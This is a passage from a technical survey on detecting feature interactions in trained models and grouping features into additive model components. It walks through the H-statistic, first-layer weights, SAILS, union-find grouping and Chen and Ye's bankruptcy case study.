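- The absolute value of the mean lets random errors cancel, but real interactions of opposite sign cancel too.
- The clustered mean divides the cases into groups of similar cases, takes the absolute value of the mean in each group, and averages the groups by size.

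For x₁x₂x₃, the second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃. If x₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its mean absolute value is 1/2, but the absolute value of its mean is 0. Splitting the cases into two clusters by the sign of x₃ raises the absolute value of the mean to 1/2 in each cluster. With more clusters, the test misses fewer real interactions but reports more false ones.

Many neural networks pose a more basic problem because they are built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for a weighted input z. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The second derivative is zero on every flat piece and does not exist at the creases. For example, the mixed second derivative of max(x₁ + x₂, 0) is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where it does not exist. Data points almost never fall exactly on that line,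 so a test based on second derivatives would find no interaction between x₁ and x₂.

Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which requires no retraining. The parameter β controls how sharp the bend is. With β = 10, the second derivative in the example is 2.5 on the former crease but only about 0.0005 where x₁ + x₂ = 1. The average therefore depends heavily on how many cases lie near the crease. A smaller β spreads the interaction over a wider area but makes the smoothed function differ more from the original model.

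Even a smooth network can be flat around every data point. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network trained on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two 0/1 features is 1. The output changes only between the four data points, so the Hessian is zero at each of them. Their method, Integrated Hessians, adds up second derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to the data point, so it includes the regions where the output changes. Chen and Ye object that the choice of path is unclear for tabular financial data.

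In Chen and Ye's bankruptcy data, second derivatives missed an interaction for another reason. For each pair of features, Chen and Ye estimated a trained network's second derivatives from small differences in the features, squared them, summed them over all companies and took the square root. The resulting matrix showed no noticeable interaction between x₁₇ (operating profit divided by financial expenses) and x₂₂ (operating expenses divided by total liabilities). Yet separating these two features lowered the AUC by 0.032 in their refitting test. In the grouped model they fitted afterwards, a higher x₂₂ raised the predicted risk of bankruptcy for most companies but lowered it for the tenth with the highest x₁₇.

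Chen and Ye suspect that the uneven distribution of x₁₇ caused the failure. About three quarters of its values lie below 10, but the largest is 2,040,800. A second derivative measures an interaction per unit of each feature. If a mixed difference of 1 built up evenly as x₁₇ rose from 10 to its maximum and x₂₂ rose by 1, the second derivative would be about 0.0000005. ReLU did not cause the failure, because this network used smooth logistic units. Dividing x₁₇ by its standard deviation would not help much, because a few extreme values determine the standard deviation. Replacing the values with their ranks would spread the companies evenly, but Chen and Ye chose refitting instead.

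### First-layer weights

Tsang and colleagues proposed a test in 2017, Neural Interaction Detection, that reads interactions from a network's weights without making any predictions. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer multiplies the features by its weights, adds the results and applies a non-linear function. Features can interact only if they feed into a common unit somewhere in the network. To save time, the method considers only the first layer. The strength of an interaction among a set of features at one unit is

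z × (the smallest absolute weight among those features)

where z measures the unit's influence on the output. To get z, the method follows every path from the unit to the output, multiplies the absolute weights along it, and adds up the paths. The final score is the total over all first-layer units.

Suppose a unit has z = 0.8 and weights of 2 on age, 1.5 on dose and 0.1 on height. It adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the score for age and dose, but only 0.08 to the score for any pair that includes height. Because the score uses the smallest weight, a unit adds nothing to the score for a feature it has no connection to, however large its other weights are.

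The same formula works for sets of any size. At each unit, the method sorts the features by weight and considers the top two, the top three and so on. With 40 features and 140 first-layer units, this gives at most 5,460 candidates, out of about a trillion possible sets. The ranking has no natural cutoff, so Tsang and colleagues bring back some refitting, adding the top-ranked interactions one at a time to an additive model until its accuracy stops improving.

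Almost every unit in an ordinary network has some weight on every feature, so Tsang and colleagues train theirs with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. They can also add small single-feature networks to keep individual effects out of the main network. This usually helps, but on one of their ten synthetic functions it reduced the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. That function contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which looks much like a sum of three separate parabolas, so the single-feature networks captured the interaction instead of the main network.

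Weights can also suggest an interaction that the network does not have, because later layers may cancel what the first layer combines:

max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0) = x₁ + x₂

Both units on the left combine x₁ and x₂, but their difference is additive. Because the method ignores the minus sign, it reports an interaction of strength 2. It also often misclassifies x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ as a three-way interaction. Janizek and colleagues point out that the method does not apply to networks with convolutions or self-attention, which rules out most image and language models.

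### Variance-based tests

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, works with any model because it uses only predictions. It relies on partial dependence, which is the model's average prediction when one or two features are set to chosen values. To calculate it for xⱼ, replace xⱼ with the same value in every row of the data, leave the other columns alone and average the predictions. Repeating this for different values gives a curve Fⱼ, and doing it for two features at once gives a surface Fⱼₖ. After centring each at zero, Fⱼₖ equals Fⱼ + Fₖ if the features do not interact. The statistic measures how far this fails:

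H²ⱼₖ = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

The sums run over the cases in the data. For the logical AND of two independent fair 0/1 features, H² is 1/3, the same as the interaction's share of the variance in the functional ANOVA.

Similar statistics test whether one feature interacts with any of the others, or whether three features interact jointly. Friedman and Popescu use them in sequence to avoid testing every combination. They tried this on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, eight of which affected the outcome. The one-against-all statistic identified the five features that interacted. The pair statistic then showed that x₁ interacted with x₂ and x₃, and the triple statistic showed that all three interacted jointly.

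The one-against-all test can find interactions that the pair test cannot. For example, in (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)(x₃ − 1/2), F₁₂ is zero everywhere, so H² for x₁ and x₂ is 0/0, but the one-against-all statistic for x₁ is 1, its maximum.

H can also be high for a pair of features that hardly affects the predictions. If their effect is tiny but entirely joint, H is 1. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing instead by the total variation in the model's predictions when the aim is to find influential interactions.

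The calculation takes many predictions because each point on a curve or surface is an average over the whole dataset. With N cases, each curve or surface takes N² predictions, so testing all pairs of ten features on 1,000 cases takes 55 million. Using a sample of the cases reduces this number.

Noise in the training data can make H positive even when the true function has no interactions. To find how large H can get by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its errors and add them back to its predictions, which produces artificial outcomes without interactions. They then train the full model on these outcomes, recalculate H, and repeat the process ten times. This requires refitting, but the same ten models can be used for every pair of features. Comparing the original H with these values also makes the test informative about the data, because they show how much interaction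 the training procedure produces when none exists.

Hooker's 2004 method scores a set of features by how much of the function's variance is lost when we replace it with the closest function that has no interaction among all the features in the set. For independent features, this is the total variance of all functional ANOVA effects that contain the set. Pairs inside a purely three-way interaction therefore get a high score.

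*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes Hooker's search for the smallest collection of effects that accounts for a chosen share of the variance. A breadth-first search assumes that higher-order interactions are probably absent, while a depth-first search assumes that only a few features matter. The share has a similar role to the separability threshold ε, but it limits the loss of variance in the model's predictions rather than the loss of accuracy on held-out data.

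### How the tests compare

| Test | Work after training | Interactions covered | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | p² + p + 2 predictions per case | Pairs | The model between one case and a baseline |
| Second derivatives | About p backward passes per case | Pairs | The model very close to the cases used |
| First-layer weights | Arithmetic on the weights | Any order | The network's connections |
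| H-statistic | N² predictions per curve or surface | Pairs, triples, one feature against the rest | The model's average behaviour, or the data if checked by refitting |
| Hooker's method | Averages for each set examined | Any order | Variance in the model's predictions |

The accuracy of these tests is harder to compare. On the ten synthetic functions of Tsang and colleagues, the average AUC was 0.92 for first-layer weights, 0.87 for Additive Groves and 0.76 for the H-statistic. But they calculated the H-statistic on a rule-based model and read the weights from a neural network, so part of the difference may come from the models. Cui and colleagues applied their clustered mean and the weight-based test to the same network, and the clustered mean ranked the true interactions higher. In each of these studies, the authors chose the test functions and their own method scored best.

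### Combinations absent from the data

All of these tests can report interactions that depend on how the model behaves where it had no training data. In the earlier example of two 0/1 features that always agree, one model may learn x₁ and another x₁x₂, and both fit the data perfectly. A mixed difference uses the missing combinations, where training did not determine either model's predictions, so it finds an interaction in the second model but not in the first. A refitting test would classify these features as separable.

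This problem is serious for the H-statistic. Partial dependence combines each chosen value with every row of the data, so with age and years since retirement it would require predictions about 25-year-olds who retired 20 years ago. ArchDetect also creates unrealistic inputs when it blanks out most of a sentence. Exact second derivatives use only the data points, but Integrated Hessians follows a path that leaves them. Yet a test that stays at the data points can miss an interaction, as in the XOR example, where the interaction was visible only away from the data.

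Friedman and Popescu tried to prevent false interactions during training. When their algorithm chooses which feature to split on next, it multiplies the score of any feature already used on that branch by a factor greater than 1. This makes a tree less likely to combine two closely correlated features when one would be enough. They recommend the largest factor that does not reduce accuracy. The method works only for tree-based models.

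Another remedy is to change how the test averages. In 2007, Hooker proposed a version of functional ANOVA that weights each combination of feature values by how common it is, so impossible combinations count for little. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), Apley and Zhu point out that this requires estimating the joint distribution of all the features, which is difficult when there are many. Their alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), moves a feature across one narrow interval at a time, using only the cases whose actual value lies in that interval. It then adds up the average changes in the prediction from one interval to the next. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses the two-feature version of ALE to measure the importance of pairwise interactions.

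The advantage of ALE may be smaller in practice than in theory. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) built predictors from single-feature explanations of trained models and found no clear difference between ALE and partial dependence on real datasets. The paper suggests that ALE benefits from handling correlated features but does worse when features interact, though its experiments did not separate the two effects or test interaction detection.

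Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, built a detector on the same local changes. To find the features that interact with xⱼ, it follows these steps:

1. Divide the range of xⱼ into intervals.
2. For each case, calculate how much the prediction changes when xⱼ moves from the lower to the upper end of its interval, and divide by the interval's width.
3. In each interval, fit an additive model that predicts these changes from the other features.
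4. Test whether each feature's curve in that model is flat, and combine the results across intervals into one value per feature. A value below 0.05 counts as an interaction.

If xⱼ interacts with nothing, changing it by a given amount has the same effect on the prediction for every case with the same xⱼ. For x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the rate of change with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Within a narrow interval of x₁, only the term 0.5x₂ varies much, so variation in the rate there reveals the interaction with x₂. The method needs two predictions per case for each feature, or 20,000 for ten features and 1,000 cases. SAILS also classifies the shape of each interaction it finds.

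Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on simulated data with nine features, three of which had no effect. In their main experiments they applied it to the true function, so the results measure detection error alone. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, it found the interacting features with very few false alarms. It also correctly did not flag a feature that had no effect but was strongly correlated (about 0.85) with x₁, the feature under study. Higher-order interactions made the results slightly worse, because the additive models in step 3 cannot represent them. The main experiments include no competing detector, so they don't show whether SAILS is more accurate than the older tests.

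Correlated features can still cause problems even when a test stays close to the data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that an interaction with one feature can also raise the scores of features correlated with it. A test may then pick a correlated feature instead of the one that interacts.

Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to a model that predicts electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. They found that solar radiation interacted with all six other features, each with a p-value below 10⁻⁹. These p-values don't measure the strength of the interactions. The predictions contain no random noise, so with thousands of cases even a weak interaction can look highly significant. Deciding which features could have separate components would still require measuring how much accuracy the model loses by separating them.

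## How pairwise interactions determine groups

The tests, whether by refitting or by probing, produce a list of interacting pairs. A group additive model divides the features into non-overlapping groups, with one component for each group. The list determines this division, but two features that do not interact may still be in the same group.

Interacting features have to share a group. If xᵢ and xⱼ were in different groups, every component would leave out at least one of them. Each component would then cancel in their mixed difference, so the model could never reproduce the interaction. The requirement spreads because a feature belongs to only one group. If x₁ has to be with x₂, and x₂ has to be with x₃, all three have to be together. Take the function

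x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₄

No term contains both x₁ and x₃, so these two features do not interact directly and would appear separable if only this pair were tested. But both interact with x₂, so any division of the three features would separate at least one interacting pair. Since x₄ interacts with nothing, the groups are {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₄}. Features linked only through other features, like x₁ and x₃, interact indirectly.

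The interaction graph makes such links easy to follow. It has a node for each feature and an edge between each pair that interacts. Two features belong to the same group if a path of edges leads from one to the other. Mathematicians call the resulting sets the connected components of the graph. (These are sets of features, whereas a component of the model is a function together with its features.)

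### Why pairwise tests are enough

Suppose the features are split into two disjoint sets, U and V. On a rectangular domain, U and V are additively separable exactly when no feature in U interacts with a feature in V. Friedman gives this rule, and its proof uses only mixed differences.

If f is the sum of a function of U and a function of V, then no pair of features across the two sets interacts, because each function leaves out one feature of the pair.

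For the other direction, define a mixed difference for whole sets. Let u and u′ be two lists of values for the features in U, and v and v′ two lists for V:

D = f(u, v) − f(u′, v) − f(u, v′) + f(u′, v′)

The move from u′ to u can be split into steps that each change one feature, and so can the move from v′ to v. The change in f over a move is the sum of the changes over its steps, so D is a sum of ordinary mixed differences, one for each combination of a step in U and a step in V. Each mixed difference involves one feature from U and one from V, with all the others fixed.

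For example, if the function is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, U is {x₁, x₂}, V is {x₃}, and every feature changes from 0 to 1, then D = 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1. Changing x₁ first gives a mixed difference of 0 with x₃, and then changing x₂ gives 1. The two differences add up to D.

If no pair across the sets interacts, every term in the sum is zero, so D is zero for all values. The same rearrangement as for two features, with reference values u₀ and v₀, then gives the split:

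f(u, v) = f(u, v₀) + [f(u₀, v) − f(u₀, v₀)]

Applying the result to each group in turn shows that a partition of the features is valid exactly when no edge joins two of its groups. Each group in a valid partition is therefore a connected component or a union of several. The connected components form a valid partition, and any other valid partition merges some of them, so they are the unique finest valid partition.

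Pan and Zhu (2017), in *Group Additive Structure Identification for Kernel Nonparametric Regression*, call the finest partition the intrinsic group additive structure. Their example is

2 + 3x₁ + 1/(1 + x₂² + x₃²) + arcsin((x₄ + x₅)/2)

The partitions {{x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₄, x₅}} and {{x₁, x₄, x₅}, {x₂, x₃}} are both valid, and neither is finer than the other. Intersecting their groups gives the finest valid partition, {{x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₄, x₅}}.

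The grouping may not be unique if the domain is not rectangular. Suppose x₂ is always equal to x₁ and the function is x₁x₃. Then the grouping {x₁, x₃}, {x₂} is valid, and so is {x₂, x₃}, {x₁}, but three single-feature groups are not. If some features are near-copies of others, the groups may depend on which copy the test selects.

Chen and Ye correctly group features that interact directly or through intermediate features. But this rule does not follow from their separability theorem, which states that if a single pair of features is separable, f splits into functions of two disjoint sets of features. In the proof, they write f as g + h, where g leaves out xᵢ and h leaves out xⱼ. They then assume that g and h each split along the same two disjoint sets, one containing xᵢ and the other xⱼ. For x₁ and x₃ in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, g is x₂x₃ and h is x₁x₂. With the sets {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, g would have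 to be the sum of a function of x₂ and a function of x₃, which is impossible. The theorem holds only if the disjoint split already exists.

Forming the groups also doesn't require testing for higher-order interactions. In a three-way interaction, for example, all three pairs interact, so the pairwise interactions already put the three features in the same group. Tsang and colleagues rely on this when they merge the overlapping pairs that ArchDetect finds into larger sets.

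Pairwise tests also avoid a search through all possible partitions of the features. As Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) note in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, the number of partitions grows faster than exponentially with the number of features. Ten features have 115,975 partitions but only 45 pairs.

### Computing the groups

A standard algorithm called union-find turns the list of pairs into groups:

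1. Put each feature in a group of its own, with itself as the group's representative.
2. For each interacting pair, look up the representatives of the two features.
3. If the representatives differ, merge the two groups and keep one representative for both.
4. After the last pair, features with the same representative form a group.

In the example x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₄, the algorithm starts with each of the four variables in its own group. Merging the groups of x₁ and x₂ gives {x₁, x₂}, {x₃}, {x₄}, and then merging the groups of x₂ and x₃ gives {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₄}. The order of the pairs doesn't affect the final groups. Refaeli and colleagues use the same algorithm to merge the overlapping terms of a finished model, as a step towards guaranteed explanations. The algorithm's running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the list, so it is negligible compared with the time spent on testing.

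Merging groups as interactions are found can make some tests unnecessary. Once x₁ and x₃ are in the same group, testing that pair cannot change the result. A group of ten features has 45 pairs, but nine well-chosen tests can be enough to form it. Every pair of features that ends up in different groups still needs a test, and most pairs are of this kind when the groups are small.

### Testing whole sets of features

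Researchers in large-scale optimization have the same grouping problem with many more variables. They want to minimize a function they can evaluate but whose formula they don't know, and each evaluation may require a slow simulation. If the variables fall into separable groups, the researchers can minimize over one group at a time. Their main method for finding the groups, differential grouping, uses mixed differences. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 pairs, and a version that tests every pair takes 500,501 evaluations.

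Ren, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization*, reduce this number by testing sets. In outline, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start a group with one variable.
2. Calculate the mixed difference between the group and all the remaining variables, moving each set from its lower bounds to its upper bounds.
3. If the result is zero, the group is complete. Otherwise, split the remaining variables into halves and test the group against each half. Drop any half that gives zero and keep halving the others until only single variables are left.
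4. Add these variables to the group and return to step 2.

Returning to step 2 is what finds indirect interactions. Ren and colleagues give the example

(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₄ − 1)²

The algorithm starts from x₁ and adds x₂, then x₃, then x₄. A test of {x₁, x₂} against x₄ alone would give zero, even though x₃ links the two sets. Two sets must together contain all the variables for a zero at every choice of values to prove that they are separable.

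Testing both halves of a set takes only two new evaluations, because the mixed difference for the whole set is the sum of the mixed differences for its halves, provided that the first half stays at its upper bounds while the second is tested. The algorithm already has the total, so it calculates the first half's mixed difference and subtracts it from the total to get the second's.

The median number of evaluations was 3,350 on benchmark functions of 1,000 variables that mixed grouped and isolated variables, and 6,960 on functions where every variable belonged to a larger group. The algorithm matched the reference groups on 29 of 35 functions. Five of the six mismatches involved the Ackley function, which the benchmark counts as separable because the best value of each variable does not depend on the others. But the function is not a sum of single-variable functions, so grouping its variables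 was correct. The sixth mismatch was an error on a function whose groups differed greatly in their influence on the result. The algorithm overestimated the rounding errors of the least influential variables and classified some interacting variables as separable.

Testing sets at only two points can also miss interactions that cancel. In (x₁ − x₂)x₃, x₃ interacts with both other variables. If every variable has bounds 0 and 1, the two pairwise differences are 1 and −1, which sum to zero in the test of x₃ against {x₁, x₂}.

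Setting a threshold is also harder for a trained model than for a function given by an exact formula. With an exact formula, the mixed differences of separable variables are zero apart from rounding errors, so Ren and colleagues can set their threshold automatically by sorting the scores and looking for one jump far larger than all the others. A neural network usually has small mixed differences even between features that do not interact in the data, so a clear jump is less likely.

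Refitting can also test whether two sets of features interact. A restricted model g + h, in which g leaves out one set and h leaves out the other, loses accuracy only if some feature in one set interacts with a feature in the other. Testing each feature against all the others would take 34 refits for Chen and Ye's 34 financial ratios, compared with 561 for all pairs. Features that show no interaction need no further tests. Refitting avoids the problem of interactions canceling at particular points, but the loss for one half of a set can no longer be calculated from the loss for the other half by subtraction.

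### How weak interactions merge groups

A single edge merges two groups, however weak the interaction. If one barely detectable interaction joins two groups of five features, the model needs a component with ten features. This component may improve accuracy only slightly, and it is far harder to interpret than the two smaller ones.

False edges have the same effect. Suppose none of 100 features interact, but the test wrongly flags each pair with probability 2%, independently of the others. This produces about 99 false edges, so each feature has about two on average. By random graph theory, around 80 of the features then end up in one group. Large groups start to form once features have more than one false edge on average, which happens at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The tree-based test's threshold of three standard deviations gives a rate of just under 1%, which is uncomfortably close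 to this point.

The partition therefore depends on the separability threshold ε. Chen and Ye's bankruptcy data provide an example with three features. Separating x₁₇ from x₂₂ lowered the full network's AUC by 0.032, separating x₁₇ from x₁₉ by 0.005, and separating x₁₉ from x₂₂ by 0.003. Different values of ε give these groups:

| ε | Interacting pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | None | {x₁₇}, {x₁₉}, {x₂₂} |
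| 0.010 | x₁₇–x₂₂ | {x₁₇, x₂₂}, {x₁₉} |
| 0.004 | x₁₇–x₂₂, x₁₇–x₁₉ | {x₁₇, x₁₉, x₂₂} |
| 0.002 | All three | {x₁₇, x₁₉, x₂₂} |

At ε = 0.004, x₁₉ and x₂₂ share a group although they pass the test as a pair. Chen and Ye chose the partition in the second row.

Lowering ε can merge groups but never split them. The partitions therefore form a tree, the same one that single-linkage clustering produces, and one round of tests is enough to draw it. A partition that stays the same over a wide range of ε is less likely to be an artifact of the chosen threshold. Chen and Ye's partition holds for any ε above 0.005 and up to 0.032.

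A high threshold ε is also risky, because it limits the loss for each pair and not for the whole partition. Suppose the features are independent and each of the 25 pairs between two groups of five has a pair effect worth 0.4% of the variance. Every pair falls below a threshold of 0.5%, but separating the two groups loses 10% of the variance. The modeller therefore also has to compare the finished grouped model with the unrestricted one.

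Several methods limit the merging directly. Tsang and colleagues keep only the three strongest pairs when they explain a sentence and the five strongest when they explain a chest X-ray. Three pairs can link at most four features into one group. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, merges only pairs whose second derivative exceeds a threshold, and also limits the size of each set. Such limits keep groups readable, but if they exclude a strong interaction, the groups no longer add up to the original function.

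Xu and colleagues treat the connected components as upper limits on the groups instead. Their method, iSHAP, explains one prediction at a time. It draws an edge only where a statistical test finds an interaction, and then looks for the partition that minimizes

(error of the sum)² + λ × (number of pairs that share a group)

where λ sets the price of each pair. A group of six contains 15 pairs, while two groups of three contain six in total. Splitting the group is therefore worthwhile if it raises the squared error by less than 9λ. In this way a weak edge can be cut even if it passed the test.

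Merging doesn't always produce large groups. Refaeli and colleagues built models from the strongest interactions they detected in neural networks trained on two medical datasets. The largest merged groups had only three or four features, out of 8 in the diabetes data and 13 in the heart disease data. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on the diabetes data and from 86.9% to 83.6% on the heart disease data, so the groups may be small partly because the models left out some interactions.

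### Disjoint groups and overlapping terms

A group can hide which of its features interact. The function f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) has one group, {x₁, x₂, x₃}, so a group additive model represents it with a single component of three features. This component gives the same values but no longer shows that x₁ and x₃ do not interact. If each feature has ten possible values, the component is a table of 1,000 numbers, while f and g need only 100 each and can be drawn as two heat maps. The difference grows quickly as more features are linked in a chain, where each feature interacts only with its neighbours. With ten features, the pairwise terms need nine tables of 100 numbers, while a single component needs a table of ten billion.

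Optimization researchers lose the benefit of grouping in such cases. Two of the functions on which Ren and colleagues tested their algorithm have 905 variables in overlapping subfunctions. The correct disjoint partition puts all 905 in one group, so it doesn't divide the problem. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (2024) criticizes most grouping methods for treating direct and indirect interactions alike, which makes it hard to identify the subfunctions and the variables they share.

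Disjoint groups have the advantage that their components are unique up to constants. With overlapping terms, any function of x₂ can move from one to the other:

f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) = [f(x₁, x₂) + t(x₂)] + [g(x₂, x₃) − t(x₂)]

Changing t changes the two heat maps but not the predictions. Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping interactions partly to avoid this ambiguity, since each group then has a definite contribution to the prediction.

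Overlapping terms may also require tests beyond pairwise ones. On a rectangular domain, a function can always be written as a sum of terms over sets of features in which every pair interacts. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₄, these sets are {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₄}, so the interaction graph shows which terms are needed. But x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ have the same graph, a triangle, so choosing between three two-feature terms and one three-feature term requires testing for a three-way interaction.

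## Models with disjoint feature groups

Once we know the groups, building the model takes little more work than building a neural additive model. With the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, one network takes x₁ and x₂ as inputs, another takes x₃, and the two are connected only when their outputs are added at the end. We train both networks together with backpropagation.

Choosing the groups is harder. Some methods test pairs of features and put those that interact in the same group. Others fit a model for each of many partitions and compare the whole models.

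### Generalized groves of neural additive models

Chen and Ye developed their 2022 method for finance, where US regulators require lenders to explain why they refuse credit. They wanted the simplest additive model that matches the accuracy of an unrestricted network. For them, simple also means that a feature keeps a plain coefficient if a straight line describes its effect well enough. The model has the form

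g(E[y | x]) = α + Σ β_u x_u + Σ f_v(x_v)

The first sum runs over the linear features, each with a coefficient β_u. The second runs over disjoint groups v of the remaining features, and each f_v is a small neural network. A group can consist of one feature. Chen and Ye call these models generalized groves of neural additive models, although the title of the 2022 paper has "gloves". Fitting one takes five steps:

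1. Train a linear or logistic regression and a full network on all the features.
2. Start with every feature linear. Try moving each one into a shared network, retrain the model each time, and keep the move that gives the smallest loss. Repeat until the loss is close to that of the full network.
3. For each pair of features in the shared network, calculate the separability matrix entry, which is the accuracy of a model that cannot combine the two.
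4. Join features that interact directly or through other features.
5. Train the final model, with one network per group and a coefficient for each linear feature.

Selecting three of 34 features in step 2 takes 34 + 33 + 32 = 99 training runs, so most of the work comes before the pairwise tests. (The published pseudocode subtracts the losses in the wrong order, which would stop the search immediately.)

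A feature must enter the shared network if its effect is curved or if it interacts with another feature. The product x₁x₂, for example, is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, but no sum of linear terms can reproduce it. The stepwise search handles interacting features like these poorly. If the outcome is the product of two independent features that are each 1 or −1, moving one of them into the network doesn't improve the fit until the other is there too. The first choices are then arbitrary, and the search may add several irrelevant features to the network before it has added both.

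### The bankruptcy data

Chen and Ye's main example predicts which Polish companies will go bankrupt within five years. The data cover 7,027 companies, of which 271 failed. After the removal of near-copies, 34 financial ratios and similar measures remained, and the stepwise search moved three of them into the shared network:

- x₁₇, operating profit divided by financial expenses
- x₁₉, the logarithm of total assets
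- x₂₂, operating expenses divided by total liabilities

The full network had an AUC of 0.913. Separating x₁₇ from x₂₂ reduced it to 0.881, separating x₁₇ from x₁₉ to 0.908, and separating x₁₉ from x₂₂ to 0.910. With a separability threshold of ε = 0.01, only the first loss counts as an interaction, and the model becomes

log-odds of bankruptcy = α + 31 linear terms + f(x₁₉) + f(x₁₇, x₂₂)

With ε = 0.004, the last two terms would merge into one component, f(x₁₇, x₁₉, x₂₂).

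Chen and Ye chose the first version. They compared it with three other models on held-out companies, and did the same for two further datasets:

| Data | Linear or logistic regression | NAM | Grouped model | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish bankruptcy (AUC, higher is better) | 0.677 | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Taiwan credit (AUC, higher is better) | 0.721 | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.759 |
| Garment productivity (error, lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.142 |

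On the bankruptcy data, most of the improvement over logistic regression comes from allowing curved effects, which the NAM already does. Grouping one pair of features closes nearly all of the remaining gap to the full network. The grouped model is also the smallest of the three neural models. If every network has five hidden units, as Chen and Ye describe, the grouped model has 67 parameters, the full network 181 and the NAM 511.

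Chen and Ye checked the interaction against the raw data. They divided each of the two features into ten intervals of about 700 companies, forming 100 boxes, and calculated the share of companies in each box that went bankrupt. Among companies in the top interval of x₁₇, bankruptcies were exceptionally common where x₂₂ was low. No other interval of x₁₇ showed this pattern, and the fitted component roughly reproduces it. But Chen and Ye show any box with at least 30 companies. At the overall bankruptcy rate, a box of 30 would contain about one bankruptcy, so the shares in the smaller boxes are very uncertain.

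The treatment of missing values raises another doubt. The data had 5,835 missing entries, and Chen and Ye replaced each with the average of its feature. The largest value of x₁₇ alone adds about 290 to that feature's average, while three quarters of the companies have values below 10, so any company with a missing x₁₇ would probably be given one of the highest values. Chen and Ye do not report which features had missing entries, so part of the unusual pattern at the top of x₁₇ could come from the replacements. They acknowledge that a better method may exist.

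The test set, a random fifth of the companies, also contains only about 54 bankruptcies. With so few, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of nearly 0.03, which is larger than the grouped model's lead over the NAM. Both models were scored on the same companies, so the difference between their AUCs is estimated more precisely than either AUC, but one split cannot show how much more precisely.

### Data that need no groups

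The Taiwan data contain 23 features for 30,000 credit-card clients, about 22% of whom defaulted. The stepwise search selected only two features, the most recent repayment status and the amount of credit. Separating them lowered the AUC from 0.764 to 0.761, which Chen and Ye treated as no loss. The final model therefore has 21 linear terms and two curves. The first missed payment raises the predicted risk sharply, while a fourth or fifth makes little difference. Chen and Ye had expected interactions, such as between late payments in different months. The pairwise tests could not have found these, because they included only one of the monthly features. But the NAM matched the full network, which suggests that the data contain no interaction large enough to improve the predictions.

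The task in the garment data is to use 13 features to predict the productivity of sewing and finishing teams at a factory in Bangladesh. The search selected only the financial incentive, whose effect levels off as the incentive grows. Because the shared network had only one feature, there was no pair to test.

Across the three datasets, the method found one group of two features. Each comparison uses one random split, and the networks are tiny, with one hidden layer of five units for the two classification tasks. Chen and Ye justify the small networks by noting that the results compare well with published ones, which they take as a sign that the data are only weakly nonlinear. Network size affects the grouping as well as the accuracy. If a five-unit network with 34 inputs fails to learn an interaction, forbidding that interaction does not reduce accuracy, and the method treats the features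 as separable.

Chen and Ye also left out random forests and boosted trees, reasoning that the grouped model is a restricted version of the full network and so should not be more accurate. But in the Taiwan results, the grouped model scored 0.007 higher than the full network. A comparison with boosted trees would show whether the full network is a strong enough baseline.

Refaeli and colleagues provide broader evidence that small groups can be enough. On nine tabular datasets, models whose merged groups stayed small scored at most about one percentage point below models with a component for every pair, and they scored higher on three.

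### Groups required by monotonicity

Features sometimes have to share a component for reasons that can't be seen in the data. Chen and Ye (2023) consider features that can be ranked by seriousness, such as felonies and misdemeanours in a model that predicts reoffending. One more felony should raise the predicted risk at least as much as one more misdemeanour, whatever the person's record. They call this strong pairwise monotonicity. The weak version requires it only when the two counts are equal.

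An additive model usually cannot satisfy the strong version. Let f_F be the curve for felonies and f_M the curve for misdemeanours, both increasing. The requirement applies to every pair of points, one on each curve, so the smallest slope of f_F must be at least as large as the largest slope of f_M. If the effect of felonies levels off, the smallest slope of f_F is zero, so the slope of f_M must be zero everywhere and misdemeanours cannot affect the prediction. Putting both features in one component avoids this, because the effect of a misdemeanour can then shrink as the number of felonies rises.

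Features that are either 0 or 1 are an exception. Each can change in only one way, so the strong and weak versions are equivalent, and two coefficients in the right order are enough.

Chen and Ye train the model with a penalty for each kind of violation. Each penalty squares every slope, or difference between slopes, that has the wrong sign and adds up the squares over a grid of feature values. They increase the weight of the penalties and retrain until the violations on the grid disappear. Grouping keeps the grid manageable because the slopes in one component depend only on that group's features. Violations can still occur between grid points, and Chen and Ye say that no certificate rules them out yet.

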